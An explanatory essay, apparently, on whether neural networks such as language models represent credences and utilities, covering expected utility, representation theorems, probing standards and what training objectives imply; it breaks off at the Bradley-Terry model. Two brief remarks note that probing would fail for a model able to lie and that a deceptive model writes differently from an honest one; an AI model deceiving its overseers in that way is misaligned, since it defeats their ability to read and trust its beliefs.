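# Whether trained neural networks represent probabilities or utilities

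## What it would mean for a network to represent a probability or a utility

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, adjusting them example by example until the outputs improve. The best-known networks today are large language models, which produce the text of chat assistants. Researchers often describe them in terms borrowed from the psychology of choice, saying that a model is "75 per cent confident" of an answer or "values" one outcome above another. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers generally mean such statements literally. To judge whether the statements are true, we need to know what a network would have to be like for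 them to be true, and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, supplies the terms for describing this.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 30 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Having a credence differs from having a belief about chances. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 99 per cent credence that Paris is in France, which is a very strong belief about Paris and doesn't involve thinking that its location is a matter of chance.

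A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome. Decision theorists calculate an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the agent's credence in that outcome, then adding up the results. According to the theory, the agent should choose the available action with the highest expected utility.

Take a person leaving for a walk. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to this person in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a credence of $p$ in rain,

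$$EU(\text{take}) = 6, \qquad EU(\text{leave}) = 10(1-p) + 0 \cdot p.$$

At a 30 per cent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, compared with 6 for taking it. At 40 per cent the two are equal, and above that the walker should take the umbrella.

Utilities must represent more than a ranking of outcomes, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes with a similar umbrella example. If getting wet were worth 5 instead of 0, the order of the outcomes would be the same (dry and unburdened, then umbrella, then wet), but the walker should now leave the umbrella behind unless the chance of rain is above 80 per cent. Doubling every original utility and adding 3 would leave the threshold at 40 per cent. So the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.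 Those relative sizes can be measured using gambles. If the walker is indifferent when the chance of rain is exactly 40 per cent, the umbrella's utility is six tenths of the way up from "wet" to "dry". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method requires knowing the probability of rain. Recovering both credences and utilities from choices alone is harder, and is addressed by representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

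### How a language model produces a distribution over words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each position in the text it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

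$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at that position. All these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. After the last layer, $L$, the model computes

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

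Here LN rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. To write text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again. Softmax makes the outputs positive and sum to 1 whatever the scores are, even in an untrained network. The fact that the outputs form a probability distribution is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about uncertainty.

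Training has two main stages. Pre-training shows the network a vast amount of text and adjusts its settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more probable. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

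It can be unclear whose credence is at issue. A model writing a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist will produce confident forecasts of both sunshine and rain. The computer scientist Wilder lists several possible believers, namely the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, and the model with a whole conversation as context. If two personas disagree about the weather, that is incoherent only if a single believer holds both views.

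### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A researcher who says that a network "represents a 30 per cent chance of rain" could mean any of three things. The output claim is that the network outputs a number that works as a probability, meaning that when it prints 30 per cent, rain follows about 30 per cent of the time. The as-if claim is that the network behaves as though it had certain credences and utilities, whatever goes on inside. The internal claim is that some variable in the activations carries the credence or utility and guides what the network does.

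The output claim can be true of a network when the as-if claim is false. Suppose a network gives excellent rain forecasts but, when asked in a separate conversation whether to take an umbrella, picks whichever option the question lists first. The as-if claim fails because the order of the options determines the network's choice, whatever the weather.

A network could instead print no forecast and contain only a long table of skies, each marked "take" or "leave". Suppose the entries exactly match the choices of a walker who switches from "leave" to "take" when the chance of rain reaches 40 per cent. The as-if claim is then true, but the internal claim is false, because the table has the same entry for a sky with a 10 per cent chance of rain as for one with a 35 per cent chance.

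The internal claim can also hold where the others fail. Post-training might teach a network to reply that it cannot forecast the weather, even though a variable inside it tracks the chance of rain and shapes its packing advice. The output claim is then false. Suppose also that the network takes the umbrella only when that variable is between 20 and 60 per cent. The difference in expected utility between taking and leaving the umbrella is linear in $p$, so it crosses zero at most once, and an expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities cannot switch twice as $p$ rises. Expected-utility maximisation therefore cannot describe the network's behaviour, even though a credence guides it.

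Without restrictions, the as-if claim is empty. If utilities may vary with the circumstances, they can fit any behaviour. For example, a network that takes an umbrella every Tuesday can be assigned a higher utility for taking one on Tuesdays. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by letting utility depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not on the description the model reads. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one hidden number per case, standing for a degree of belief, predicts a model's answers to many different prompts. They point out that a single real number could encode any behaviour if the decoding rule were flexible enough, so for a choice between two actions they require that the probability of choosing one of them only rise, or only fall, as the number grows.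 *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) combines models' decisions about accepting contracts with their own reported chances of success to compute the utility function over money that each model approximately follows. Such a function summarises a model's choices but does not show whether anything in the network stores it.

The more ambitious programme of *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) depends on the internal claim. It proposes "thought logging", a system that would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system and list its attitudes over time, in principle including credences and utilities. For that, it is not enough for the activations to carry information about the weather. Hofweber and colleagues draw a comparison with tracks in snow, which carry information about passing animals without giving the snow any knowledge of them.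 Activations could likewise carry information about rain that an observer could read but the network doesn't use in its own computation.

### Why the probability of a word is not a credence

A language model's credences can't be read directly from its output probabilities. As Hofweber and colleagues stress, an output probability estimates how likely a token is to come next in a text, whereas a credence applies to a whole proposition. Suppose a model gives 30 per cent to "rain" after the words "Tomorrow it will". That is not a credence of 0.3 in rain, nor is the other 70 per cent a credence in dry weather, since much of it goes to words such as "be" and "probably", which leave the weather open.

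One could add up the probabilities of all the continuations that mean rain, but Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, find this method hard to generalise. In a coin-tossing case, "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" clearly belong together, but it is unclear where to put "probably heads". Even a perfect total would measure what people write, and people do not mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because yellow is too ordinary to mention.

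Post-training adds a different distortion. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a model rewarded for guessing correctly does best by always answering "heads". It is then right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) if it answers "heads" at random on 60 per cent of occasions. The best policy therefore gives the word "heads" a probability of 1, though the right credence is 0.6. Similarly, a model trained to answer "Will it rain?" correctly in one word should give "no" a probability of 1 when the chance of rain is 30 per cent.

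Hofweber and colleagues nonetheless think that token probabilities can be made into credences. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and define

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If a model assents to a proposition with probability 0.24, dissents with 0.56 and evades the question with 0.20, its credence is 0.3, the probability of assent divided by the total probability of assent and dissent. This definition handles synonyms and evasions well, and it assigns a number to a proposition. It does not correct for the incentive to guess, which would push the ratio towards 0 or 1 even in a model with moderate confidence. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural to treat the ratio as a measure of strength of belief, but that claim needs independent support. They also note that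 the method would fail for a model able to lie.

Wagner and Abend prefer to have the model write the probability as part of its answer. If it writes "there is a 30 per cent chance of rain", the 0.3 differs from the probability of generating the characters "30". The stated probability applies to the right object, an event in the world. But Keeling and Street cite a warning by researchers who train models to state their confidence: a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Another common technique is to ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. This avoids self-report, but it does so by sampling from the token distribution, which brings back the problem with guessing.

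### Four standards for a belief-like representation

We can learn a person's credence by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) doubt that this works for a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers have complete access to the network's activations, so they can train a probe, a simple model that takes activations as input, to identify what the network treats as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for judging whether a probe has found something belief-like.

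The first is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, the probe's decoded values should be largely right. If the values are credences, they should do well under a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is smallest on average when a forecaster reports its true probability. One such rule uses the squared distance from the truth. For a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 0. Accuracy alone is too weak because test questions need settled answers, and on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. For example, in earlier work Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes that had scored above 80 per cent on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negations like "Paris is not the capital of France".

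Coherence requires the decoded values to obey the laws of probability. If rain gets 0.3, no rain must get 0.7, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its value. The method should also work on compound sentences, so a probe that works on "it will rain" and "the train will be late" should also work on the two joined by "and". A researcher can check all this without knowing which sentences are true. The weakness is that many things other than belief can be coherent, including the credences of a fictional character and a record of what most Westerners believe.

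Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works for arithmetic and weather. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the investigator's convenience. A network might track truth by one method for places and another for numbers, and it would then in some sense have beliefs without a single representation of them. Uniformity would also not be enough, since a variable that tracks whether a statement sounds like an encyclopaedia could work the same way across all subjects.

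The last standard, use, distinguishes a belief from something that only carries information, such as tracks in the snow. The network must use the representation as a belief when it works out what to write. Researchers test this by intervening on the representation. If a variable carries the credence in rain, pushing it from 0.3 to 0.5 should change the advice from leaving the umbrella to taking it, and should also change what the model writes about picnics. A change in the advice alone is not enough evidence, because pushing a variable that merely favours the word "umbrella" could have the same effect. It is also often unclear which changes a belief ought to produce, since nobody has a full account of the algorithm a language model runs. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

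Yamin and colleagues present their work as a way of putting "use" into practice. They compare the probabilities a model reports with the decisions it makes, without looking inside the model. This test is weaker than the one Herrmann and Levinstein describe, because passing it would support only the as-if claim.

### What the same standards would ask of a utility

Herrmann and Levinstein write only about belief, but most of their standards, except accuracy, have a counterpart for utility. We can check a probability of rain against whether it rains, but no fact about the weather makes it correct to assign a dry walk a utility of 10. The nearest substitute for accuracy is that utilities read from the network in one set of choices should predict its choices in another.

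For utilities, coherence means satisfying the axioms of preference. Transitivity requires that a network that prefers a dry walk to carrying an umbrella, and carrying an umbrella to getting wet, also prefers the dry walk to getting wet. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Tests of completeness can mislead because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, completeness is automatic when preference just means choice and the chooser has to pick something. A model told to answer "A" or "B" will satisfy it even if it has no view about the options. Gambles are a harder test, since the value of a gamble should be the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

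Uniformity would require a common scale for all outcomes. If we used one decoder for weather outcomes and another for sums of money, each with its own zero and unit, we could not work out from them how much the walker would pay to stay dry.

Showing that the network uses a utility would again require intervention. In the umbrella example, if a researcher raises the variable for getting wet from 0 to 5, the network should start taking the umbrella at an 80 per cent chance of rain instead of 40 per cent, while its rain forecast stays the same. Raising its credence in rain should change both the forecast and the choice. Without this contrast, a researcher could easily mistake something else, such as an expected utility, for a utility. For example, the activations might hold a 7 for leaving the umbrella and a 6 for taking it. Those numbers predict the choice, and altering them changes it, but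 the 7 is an expected utility, which already combines credence and utility. A walker who gives rain a 30 per cent chance and values a dry walk at 10 arrives at 7, and so does one who gives rain a 65 per cent chance and values a dry walk at 20.

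## How far choices determine an agent's probabilities and utilities

We could predict whether a walker would take an umbrella if we knew how likely they thought rain was and how much they valued each outcome. Representation theorems support the reverse inference, from choices to credences and utilities. They appear to let us attribute both to a system we can observe only from outside, such as a person or a network whose internals we don't examine. How far choices determine these credences and utilities depends on what the agent is choosing between.

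### What the theorems assume and deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places four axioms on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose prizes have known probabilities. Completeness and transitivity require the agent to rank all lotteries in a consistent order. Continuity requires that if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. (This is the indifference point that put the umbrella six tenths of the way from "wet" to "dry".) Independence requires that if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged. An agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The only other functions that represent the agent's preferences in this way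 are those of the form $au + b$ with $a > 0$.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. Their preference for the certain $2,400 requires

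$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and their other preference requires exactly the reverse. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

In most decisions, the agent isn't told the probabilities of the outcomes. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers these cases. The agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage's sure-thing principle resembles independence: states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Another axiom, state neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. From these and four further axioms, Savage derived a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to a positive linear change. The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on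 a coin landing heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Repeating the comparison with chance devices whose odds are more finely spaced narrows that person's credence in rain down to a number.

This result requires preferences over a huge set of acts, including every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these acts are nonsensical, such as the Encyclopedia's example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

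Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by having agents rank propositions, including propositions about what they themselves do. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true:

$$Des(X) = \sum_i Des(X_i)\,P(X_i \mid X).$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching theorem. Its main axiom, averaging, requires that when $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true, "$X$ or $Y$" never ranks above both or below both. The price is a much weaker uniqueness result, because probability and desirability can shift together. To see how, fix the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, choose a small constant $c$, and set

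$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + c\,Des(X)\big), \qquad Des'(X) = \frac{Des(X)}{1 + c\,Des(X)}.$$

The transformation leaves the product of probability and desirability unchanged for every proposition, so each proposition's desirability is still the probability-weighted average over the ways it could be true. The order of desirability also stays the same. Suppose dry and wet weather each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. With $c = 0.5$, dry weather gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 0.67, while wet weather gets 0.25 and −2. An agent who gives wet weather a probability of 0.5 can therefore have the same preferences over all propositions as one who gives it 0.25. The transformation fails only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

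According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher James Joyce thinks this is as it should be, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle what someone believes. He proposes adding conditions on the agent's comparative confidence, which requires facts about belief that come from somewhere other than choice.

### The same choices from different credences

Savage's theorem delivers a unique probability, but the uniqueness depends on an assumption about utility, as the umbrella example shows. The original walker, Ada, has a credence of 0.3 in rain, and Bruno has a credence of 0.6. Compared with Ada, he cares half as much about what happens in the rain and 1.75 times as much about what happens in dry weather, perhaps because a friend joins him only on dry days.

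| | Ada | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, rain | 6 | 3 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, dry | 6 | 10.5 |
| Utility of leaving it, rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it, dry | 10 | 17.5 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 7 | 7 |

For Bruno, taking the umbrella is worth $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 10.5 = 6$ and leaving it is worth $0.4 \times 17.5 = 7$. Both of them leave it at home. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general rule. If an agent has credence $p_i$ in state $i$ and utilities $u$, then any other credences $q_i$ that are above zero in every state produce the same choices when combined with the utilities

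$$v_i(x) = \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,u(x).$$

The factors for Bruno are $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. One could even give every agent the same credences, such as equal credences for all states, and represent all the differences between agents in their utilities.

Bets don't reveal that Ada and Bruno have different credences. A prize payable if it rains is worth 10 to Ada in the rain, so its expected utility for her is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The same prize is worth 5 to Bruno in the rain, so its expected utility for him is $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. An experimenter who measured Bruno's credence by his bets would get 0.3 instead of 0.6. New evidence doesn't make their choices differ either, if both update by Bayes' rule and agree on how likely the evidence is in each kind of weather. If they see clouds that are twice as common before rain as before a dry day, Ada's credence in rain rises to 0.46 and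 Bruno's to 0.75, and both now take the umbrella.

Ada and Bruno make the same choices, so if hers satisfy Savage's axioms, his do too. The axioms require Bruno to rank outcomes the same way in rain and in dry weather, which he does, but they cannot require that outcomes matter equally to him in both. Savage's probability is unique only among descriptions that give each outcome the same utility in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue in *State-dependent utilities* that the "unique" probability depends on which outcomes the theorist treats as constant, meaning equally good in every state, and that there are often several reasonable ways to decide this.

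Baccelli points out that the problem affects probabilities more than utilities. The order of outcomes within each state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same in Ada's description as in Bruno's, and many decision theorists want nothing more from a utility function. Choices therefore reveal a good deal about what an agent wants in each state but almost nothing about how likely the agent thinks the states are. They fix the total weight the agent gives to what happens in the rain, but they don't show how much of that weight is credence and how much is concern.

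A researcher must therefore get a language model's probabilities from somewhere other than its choices. The researcher can state the odds in the question, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, and assume that the model uses them, or can ask the model for its forecast. Ada and Bruno would give different answers to a question about the weather if they answered honestly.

### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

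So far the agents have at least been consistent. But utilities that vary with the circumstances can fit any behaviour, as with the umbrella taken every Tuesday, and there is a general recipe for constructing them. Let $\pi(s)$ be whatever a system does on input $s$, and define

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a utility function $R_\pi$ from a system's behaviour, so that the action the system picks always has the highest value. This definition would work even for a falling stone, and it predicts nothing, since we need to know the behaviour before we can write down the utilities.

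People do something similar less openly when they explain away an odd choice. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can always say that the shopper gets a special satisfaction from a bargain on groceries. But if utility includes every such impulse and habit, it is just whatever part of our preferences our beliefs don't explain, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

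If utilities are held fixed across inputs, as Yamin and colleagues do, the claim again rules out some patterns of choice. For example, given ten descriptions of the sky, each with a different known chance of rain, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to decide when to take an umbrella. An agent whose utilities depend only on the action and the weather can switch between taking and leaving the umbrella at most once as the chance of rain rises. Only 20 of the 1,024 patterns meet this condition (ignoring ties), so a system that produces one of them has passed a real test.

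Fixing the utilities isn't enough if the credences are free. Any of the 1,024 patterns would fit Ada's utilities if we gave her a credence in rain of 0.9 for every sky under which she takes the umbrella and 0.1 for every other sky. An informative test has to constrain both utilities and credences, which is why tests on diagnosis tasks compare a model's decisions with probabilities obtained separately.

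Applying expected utility theory still requires deciding which differences between outcomes count. A cycle of preferences disappears if "a dry walk when I could have had an umbrella" is a different outcome from "a dry walk when I could have got wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two responses. Some philosophers restrict how outcomes may be described, either by trading off fit against simplicity or by ruling that certain differences are not reasonable grounds for preference. Others accept that the theory can describe anyone, and treat it as a way of organising an agent's attitudes. Empirical work on networks needs a restriction, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the data.

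### Inferring the aims of an agent that makes mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann model the agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is now a planner, a procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

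Even so, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any behaviour $\pi$ there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The ambiguity remains even if we exclude planners that ignore their reward. For any planner $p$ and reward $R$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, where $-p$ does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Ada may be a competent walker who hates getting wet, or she may love getting wet and always choose the option she likes least.

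Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the realistic pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. An empty planner paired with a reward of zero is close to this minimum, since it is hardly more complex than the behaviour. A realistic pair needs a longer program, they argue, because it must also separate the agent's mistakes from its aims. Its negative is about as simple as the original. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can contrive a language in which the realistic pair is shortest, so this part of the argument holds only for "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has defined precisely.

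Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. Humans evidently share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Studies that fit utilities to language models' choices make such an assumption when they treat departures from the fitted utilities as random noise.

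The result assumes that behaviour is the only evidence, which limits how far it applies to networks. A researcher who can examine a network's computation could distinguish a lookup table from a procedure that compares outcomes. The reversed pair would be harder to rule out, because a program that picks the largest of several numbers differs very little from one that picks the smallest of their negatives. The researcher would need to know how else the network uses the numbers.

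### A formal version of the intentional stance

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance when we explain a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) formulates a simplified version of this idea mathematically. It describes a system as a transducer, which at each step receives an input, produces an output, possibly at random, and then changes into another transducer depending on that input and output. The observer pairs the system with an imagined environment that takes the system's actions as inputs, returns its sensory signals, and emits a hidden signal of success or failure. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes and the success signal represents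 what it supposedly wants, and the two vary together, as with Ada and Bruno.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. McGregor and colleagues ask which systems have an attribution that makes their behaviour the only optimal one, and prove that these are exactly the deterministic systems. Randomising can be optimal only when the options are equally good. If a language model recommends the umbrella in 70 per cent of its samples, and that is optimal for some goal, then always recommending it is also optimal, so the goal doesn't explain the 70 per cent. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and with limited memory a random policy can be the only optimal one.

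If an attribution fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the system's next observation, but the update differs from the standard Bayesian one by also assuming that success has not yet happened. Suppose a castaway fires a flare that a passing ship has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, and cannot tell whether it did. An onlooker would now put the probability of a sighting at 50 per cent, but under the attributed belief it is zero, because the castaway's next action matters only if nobody saw the flare. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They also show how to construct a different attribution for the same system that updates in the ordinary Bayesian way. So two observers could disagree about what the castaway believes after firing the flare, and the castaway's behaviour would not show either of them to be wrong. McGregor and colleagues regard this variety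 as a strength of their account, since for Dennett the stance is something an observer chooses to take.

### Whether the representation describes the agent

Even if a single pair of credences and utilities fits all of a system's choices, Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems give us no reason to think the system has those credences and utilities. We can represent a cash machine as a hard-working bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stay the same. He now believes that a certain act would endanger Irene Adler and wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorems still assign him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

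A representation theorem's probability and utility functions need some connection to the agent's mind, and Meacham and Weisberg think every candidate fails. If the connection is an empirical hypothesis, the evidence is against it for humans, who systematically violate the axioms and whose choices fit rival theories better. If "credence" is instead defined as whatever the theorem assigns, then most people have no credences, and those who do maximise expected utility automatically. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, shares this worry and prefers to start from credences justified by their closeness to the truth.

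Lyle Zynda had raised a more mathematical objection in 2000. We can replace each credence $p$ by $9p + 1$, which turns Ada's 0.3 for rain into 3.7 and her 0.7 for dry weather into 7.3. We then change the rule for combining these numbers with utilities. For each state, we multiply the number by the utility as usual, but subtract the utility before adding up the results. Leaving the umbrella now scores $(7.3 \times 10 - 10) + (3.7 \times 0 - 0) = 63$ and taking it scores $(7.3 \times 6 - 6) + (3.7 \times 6 - 6) = 54$. These scores are nine times the old ones, so the choices are the same, but the new numbers are not probabilities. Why, then, should we say that Ada has probabilistic credences rather than these?

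*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the best answer to Zynda, by comparing credence with length. We normally measure length on a scale where the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. We could use a scale where they multiply, and rewrite the laws of physics to suit, without changing the rods. Zynda's numbers are likewise the old credences in a new notation. On this account, two descriptions are equivalent if we can translate credences into credences and utilities into utilities, each independently of the other, and every combination still gives the same preferences. Zynda's alternative meets this condition, but the change from Ada to Bruno doesn't. An outcome worth 6 to Ada is worth 3 to Bruno in the rain and 10.5 in dry weather, so we can't translate the utility without specifying the weather. So on this account Ada and Bruno differ psychologically, although they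 choose alike.

That removes Zynda's objection but leaves the one about the cash machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* briefly replies that if an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory, the best explanation is usually that real beliefs and desires produced them. This is reasonable for a person, whom we already know to have beliefs and desires of some kind. It is weaker for a network, because a table of memorised answers may also be a plausible explanation. Choices that still fit the theory in situations unlike the training data would count against the table, and so would evidence from the network's activations. The inference can succeed, but it relies on more than the theorems and the choices they take as input.

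### Why nothing guarantees that a trained network satisfies the axioms

Each theorem is conditional on the axioms. Whether a given network satisfies them is a separate question, which the proofs leave entirely open.

People sometimes try to close this gap with money pumps, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) mentions as the usual defence of transitivity. An agent that prefers a dry walk to carrying an umbrella, the umbrella to getting wet, and getting wet to a dry walk would pay a little for each exchange and end up where it started, but poorer. This shows that an agent with cyclic preferences loses money if it is offered those trades. But training adjusts a network in response to the training examples, so if none of them penalises the cycle, the argument gives no reason to expect training to remove it. Humans also suffer losses from inconsistency, yet the experiments that Meacham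 and Weisberg cite found people violating both transitivity and independence.

The axioms also cover far more choices than any training set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's apply to every mixture of every pair of lotteries, and Savage's to every assignment of outcomes to states. A language model will answer questions about almost any of these, but it can perform well on its training examples without its answers being consistent with each other. Researchers can test only finitely many of those answers.

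The theorems assume a fixed ranking of the options, which a network may not have. If a model picks the umbrella in 70 per cent of samples under one wording and 40 per cent under another, a researcher has to decide which wordings count and what percentage amounts to a preference before testing whether the preferences are transitive. A theorem that trained networks maximise expected utility would therefore need premises about the data, the training objective and how close the trained network comes to the best possible score on that objective.

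## What training objectives ask a network to compute

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. For each common objective, we can work out what a perfect learner, with unlimited data and capacity, would output. It would output probabilities if trained to predict text, expected utilities if trained to predict rewards, and a mixture of the two if trained the way chat assistants usually are.

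### Logarithmic loss and the next token

Pre-training uses logarithmic loss. If the next token is $y$ and the network gave it probability $q(y)$, the loss is $-\log q(y)$. When the next word is "rain", the loss is 1.20 for a network that gave it probability 0.3 and 0.11 for one that gave it 0.9.

Suppose the true probabilities after some text are $p$. The average penalty for outputting $q$ exceeds the average penalty for outputting $p$ by

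$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative. Since $\log x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) \le 0.$$

Under logarithmic loss, only the true probabilities give the lowest average penalty. The same is true of squared error, so both are strictly proper scoring rules. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses "strictly proper" for losses with this property. The two losses penalise overconfidence differently. If a network gives probability zero to something that then happens, the penalty is 1 under squared error and infinite under logarithmic loss.

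The "true probability" here is a frequency in text. Where the text reports the weather faithfully, as in a log of barometer readings and the weather that followed, the probability of the word "rain" is also the probability of rain given the readings. In other text the two probabilities can differ, as with the bananas that language models describe as green, and a perfect text predictor gives the probability of the word.

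### Squared error on returns, and comparisons between answers

Many reinforcement learning systems include a network that predicts the return, meaning the total reward still to come. If the return is a random quantity $G$ and the network predicts $v$, the average squared error is

$$E[(G-v)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + (E[G]-v)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $v$, so the best prediction is the expected return. If $G$ is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the expected return is the probability of rain, say 0.3. If $G$ is instead 10 for a dry walk and 0 for a wet one, the expected return is 7, which is the walker's expected utility for leaving the umbrella at home. The 7 combines probability with reward, so recovering the chance of rain from it requires knowing both rewards.

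Chat assistants usually learn from a different kind of data. Human raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their picks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

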